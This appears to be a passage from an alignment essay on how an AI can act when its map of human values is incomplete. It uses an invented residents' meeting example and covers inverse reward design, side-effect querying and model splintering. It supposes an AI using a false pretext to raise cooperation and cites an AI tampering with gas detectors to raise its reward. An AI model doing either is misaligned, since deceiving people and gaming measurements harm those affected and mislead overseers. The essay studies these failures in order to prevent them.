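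A more useful bound therefore limits how much the meeting can change D. Let p be the probability of respectful treatment without a meeting, and suppose that a meeting lowers it by at most d. The advantage of holding the meeting is then at least

0.65 + 2(p − d) − (0.35 + 2p) = 0.30 − 2d.

The meeting is better as long as d is below 0.15, and the AI doesn't need to know p. If p is 0.5 and a false pretext lowers it to 0, a meeting that turns out to rest on a false pretext with probability q lowers p by d = 0.5q on average, so it is worthwhile if q is below 0.30. For someone who cares more about respect, with U = Y + 10D, d would have to be below 0.03.

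This seems to be the best use of bounds, because the AI can report the threshold and let the person judge whether the meeting could do that much damage, which may be easier than giving an exact probability. But no test of the map can confirm the person's judgment while D is unmapped.

### Using several utility functions

Trust (W) may have several candidate counterparts in the AI's model, such as what the residents do for each other and what they write about each other. In a variation on the invented example, each candidate normally has a probability of 0.5, and fines lower only the second, to 0.1. Fines still reduce cooperation to 0.45, but this doesn't show which candidate is trust, because anger at the landlord could also explain the drop.

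With U = Y + 2W, the AI now has two utility functions, one for each candidate.

| Option | Probability of cooperation | Expected utility if trust is what residents do | Expected utility if trust is what residents write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | 0.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Fines | 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| No meeting | 0.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

A cautious rule is to prefer one option to another only if it is better by both functions. Under this rule, an invitation is better than either alternative, and the AI can send it without finding out what trust is. The rule also suits terms that refer only in part, like Newton's "mass", since it resembles Field's rule that a sentence is true if it is true on both readings.

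The rule doesn't rank fines against no meeting, so the AI has incomplete preferences rather than being indifferent. If the two options were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Here, improving "no meeting" by 0.01 still leaves it worse than fines according to the first function.

An AI with incomplete preferences can switch between options and end up with a worse version of the one it started with. Suppose it has decided against a meeting. It switches to fines, since the rule ranks neither option above the other, and then returns to its first decision after sending threatening letters, which lower the score by 0.05 on both functions. The rule never ranked the new option below the one the AI was leaving, but the result is worse than the starting point on both functions. The AI can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and refusing any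 option that is worse than one of them on every function.

The more candidates the AI keeps, the fewer options are acceptable under all of them. If it keeps a hundred possible meanings of trust, almost any action will be worse than doing nothing by at least one of them, which leads back to paralysis. Keeping only a few candidates is also risky because, as Neth points out, a set of proxies can still miss something important if none of them measures it.

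*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) offers a way to decide which utility functions to keep. It treats the reward function a person writes as evidence about what that person wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think about lava because there is none where she expects the robot to work. A reward function that penalizes lava would produce the same behaviour there, so the robot should consider it just as plausible as the one Alice wrote.

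In simplified notation, they assume that

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is how well the robot would do, by the true reward, if it followed the stated reward in the environment the designer had in mind. The number β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible true reward. The robot draws a sample of these rewards and chooses the route with the best worst case among them.

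One of their experiments resembles the two candidates for trust. The robot has two sensors that always agree about the terrain during training. In the test, one sensor reads lava as grass and the other reads it as the target. A robot that follows the stated reward literally may head for the lava, while one that uses inverse reward design goes to a target that both sensors agree on. The robot using inverse reward design also avoided lava in tests where it had no variable for lava, only raw measurements of the terrain. But every method did worse when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that sorted the terrain into grass, dirt and target, partly because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

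Comparing options by their worst case over several utility functions has a technical problem. Adding a constant to one utility function doesn't change which options it favours, but it can change which option has the best worst case. In the table, the worst case is 0.65 for fines and 1.35 for no meeting, so the AI should not impose fines. If we add 1 to every number in the last column, the worst cases become 1.45 for fines and 1.35 for no meeting, so the AI should impose fines.

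Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure rewards relative to a reference point. The typical outcome in the training environment worked best in their tests. For the residents, the reference point could be no meeting. Fines are then worth 0.10 by the first function and −0.70 by the second, so the AI leaves the residents alone. With this reference point, the AI departs from the status quo only for an option that is better by every function.

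Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this method makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, including things Alice would have liked, such as a giant pot of gold. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes a reasonable approximation to the true one.

### Leaving things as they are

If an AI doesn't know how much people value something, it could try to leave that thing unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this would solve the problem in their model. Their proxy is the person's utility function with the omitted attributes fixed at their initial values. As long as those attributes don't change, the proxy equals the true utility, so increasing the proxy also increases the true utility.

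For U = Y + 2W, the AI could then maximize cooperation without knowing how much trust there is. But if the value of cooperation depends on trust, as in U = Y(1 − 3W), the AI also needs to know the initial level of W, which the partial map doesn't provide.

The greater difficulty, which Neth also raises, is keeping something constant without being able to measure it. Researchers have tried to avoid this by limiting changes to the world as a whole. But in the residents' case, even an honest invitation changes thousands of the AI's variables, since it affects who goes where and who talks to whom, while replacing it with a lie may change only a few more words in a letter. A limit on total change that is loose enough to allow the meeting would therefore also allow the lie.

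### Asking the person

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of a robot's surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it has no instructions about. The robot can ask the user about features in the last group, choosing its questions in two steps, but it leaves each feature alone until the user gives permission to change it.

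1. Find the relevant features. A feature is relevant if, for some combination of answers, the robot's best plan would change it.
2. Choose a limited number of relevant features to ask about in a single query. The robot picks the query with the smallest maximum regret, which is how much worse its plan could turn out than if it had asked the best other query.

In their example, a robot has to switch something off as quickly as possible. The shortest path would dirty a carpet, and the alternatives involve opening a door or moving boxes that might contain something fragile. The robot doesn't ask about another door and another box, because no answer would make it worth changing them. In tests on 1,500 random grids with ten carpets each, the method found queries as good as those from an exhaustive search, in less time. Its advantage over a simpler method was largest when the robot could ask about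 only a few of many relevant carpets.

For the residents, this method removes some questions immediately. If the AI is allowed to send an honest invitation, it never needs to ask about fines, because they produce less cooperation than the invitation whatever the person would answer. It would ask about a false pretext only if lying were easier than writing an honest invitation.

But permission is a crude substitute for a utility function. A person with U = Y + 2D would reject a plan that is certain to destroy respect, since cooperation can't make up for the loss. The same person would accept a risk to respect up to the threshold of 0.15, but a robot that must never change D could not take that risk. Every plan may also have some doubtful side effect. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) aim to have the agent ask about as few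 side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

Questions take up people's time, so the AI needs some idea of what an answer is worth. Suppose an ordinary invitation is impossible, but another route would be as good as one if the person considers it respectful and as bad as a false pretext otherwise. With U = Y + 2D, its expected utility is 1.65 or 0.65. If the AI thinks the person would approve with probability 0.6, using the route without asking is worth

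0.6 × 1.65 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 1.25,

which is less than the 1.35 for no meeting. If it asks first, it can use the route when the person approves and do nothing otherwise, which is worth

0.6 × 1.65 + 0.4 × 1.35 = 1.53.

The answer is therefore worth 0.18, and the AI should ask if the burden of the question on the person is less than that. The burden is probably that small for one question about a letter, but not for a thousand questions about a thousand similar letters.

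People can also correct an AI while it is working. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources used to raise it slightly. They assume that the AI doesn't waste resources, so it lowers an omitted attribute only to raise one in the proxy. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, small improvements in it also improve true utility. The person can then update the proxy as the sensitivities change, if the AI doesn't change the world too quickly. If the proxy always contains the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the AI keeps the others constant, the process converges on the best possible state.

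Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute and its effect on true utility, and people use proxies because they can't do that. Neth suggests a more modest approach, in which people let the AI optimize their best proxy, stop it when things start getting worse, and then look for a better proxy. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, but even this can be hard to tell. In the false pretext example, nobody ever discovers the lie, so the person would see more cooperation and have no reason to stop the AI.

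To describe an unmapped variable to the person, the AI has to describe how its actions would bring about their results. It can't ask whether it may change D, because it doesn't know which of its actions do so. Describing only the resulting meetings and cooperation doesn't help either, since an honest invitation and a lie look the same in those terms.

Anyone can answer the question "May I tell the residents that the meeting is about something else?" But many differences between routes may have no short description in words the person understands, and the AI must decide which details to mention. The person can judge only what they are shown, as with the pictures of possible worlds in Wentworth's example. If the description leaves out the false statement, the person may approve a route without knowing that it involves a lie.

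### Values that refer to nothing

Some human variables, such as the happiness of ghosts, have no counterpart because they refer to nothing. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has studied a wider class of cases, which he calls model splintering, where features and concepts that are valid in one model of the world are no longer valid in another. When this makes a value function invalid, he calls it value splintering. *Technical model refinement formalism* describes a model by its features, its possible environments and a probability distribution, to represent the change from one imperfect model to another.

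Some of Armstrong's cases are much less dramatic than the loss of ghosts. In one, an AI is rewarded when detectors around the world give lower readings for the concentration of a gas in the atmosphere. The readings normally match the concentration, but not after the AI has tampered with the detectors. Armstrong suggests that most of our labels describe collections of correlated features rather than fundamental concepts, so they stop working when the features are no longer correlated. Trust would splinter in this way if fines caused what residents write to no longer match what they do for each other.

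In response, Armstrong proposes extending the concept or value to the new situation. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) describes retraining on new data during deployment as essential for this, and counts a value as successfully extrapolated if the reward extends from one context to another. That is a reasonable goal, but several extensions may fit all the old cases equally well. New data helps choose between them only if it contains information about what the person wants in the new cases.

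Another invented variation shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the person believes that the ghosts of former residents live in the building and are happy as long as somebody looks after the memorial garden. The person's utility function is U = Y + 2G, where G is 1 if the ghosts are happy. The AI's model contains no ghosts. The AI could make cooperation more likely by replacing the garden with a meeting room. It can treat the value of G in three ways.

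| Treatment of the value | What the AI would do |
|---|---|
| Drop it | Build the room |
| Move it to what the person used as a sign of G | Keep the garden |
| Return to the person's reasons, such as wanting people to remember the dead | Perhaps build the room and display the names of former residents in it |

Dropping the value is easy to defend if the ghosts don't exist. No action can then affect them, and since the utility function is additive, the missing term can't change the choice. But if cooperation were worth more when the ghosts approved of it, as in U = Y(1 + G), the AI would still have to decide how much cooperation is worth without any ghosts. The variable may also refer to something real, since a failed search for a counterpart is weak evidence that it doesn't. In that case, the AI has omitted something the person values.

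Moving the value to the garden keeps the AI's behaviour close to what the person expects. But the person might not care about the garden if they stopped believing in ghosts. The garden is also a proxy, so an AI that optimized it strongly might put the garden's condition ahead of the residents' needs.

Returning to the person's reasons seems most faithful to what they care about, but it depends on questions they may be unable to answer. Someone who has always thought of the dead as ghosts may not know what they would want if there were none. They may have no further reason for caring about the ghosts, or may give different reasons on different days. An AI that first persuaded them that ghosts don't exist would be changing the values it was supposed to transfer. Until the person has had time to think, the AI should probably hold the meeting somewhere else, because the room can still be built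 later but the garden may be impossible to restore.
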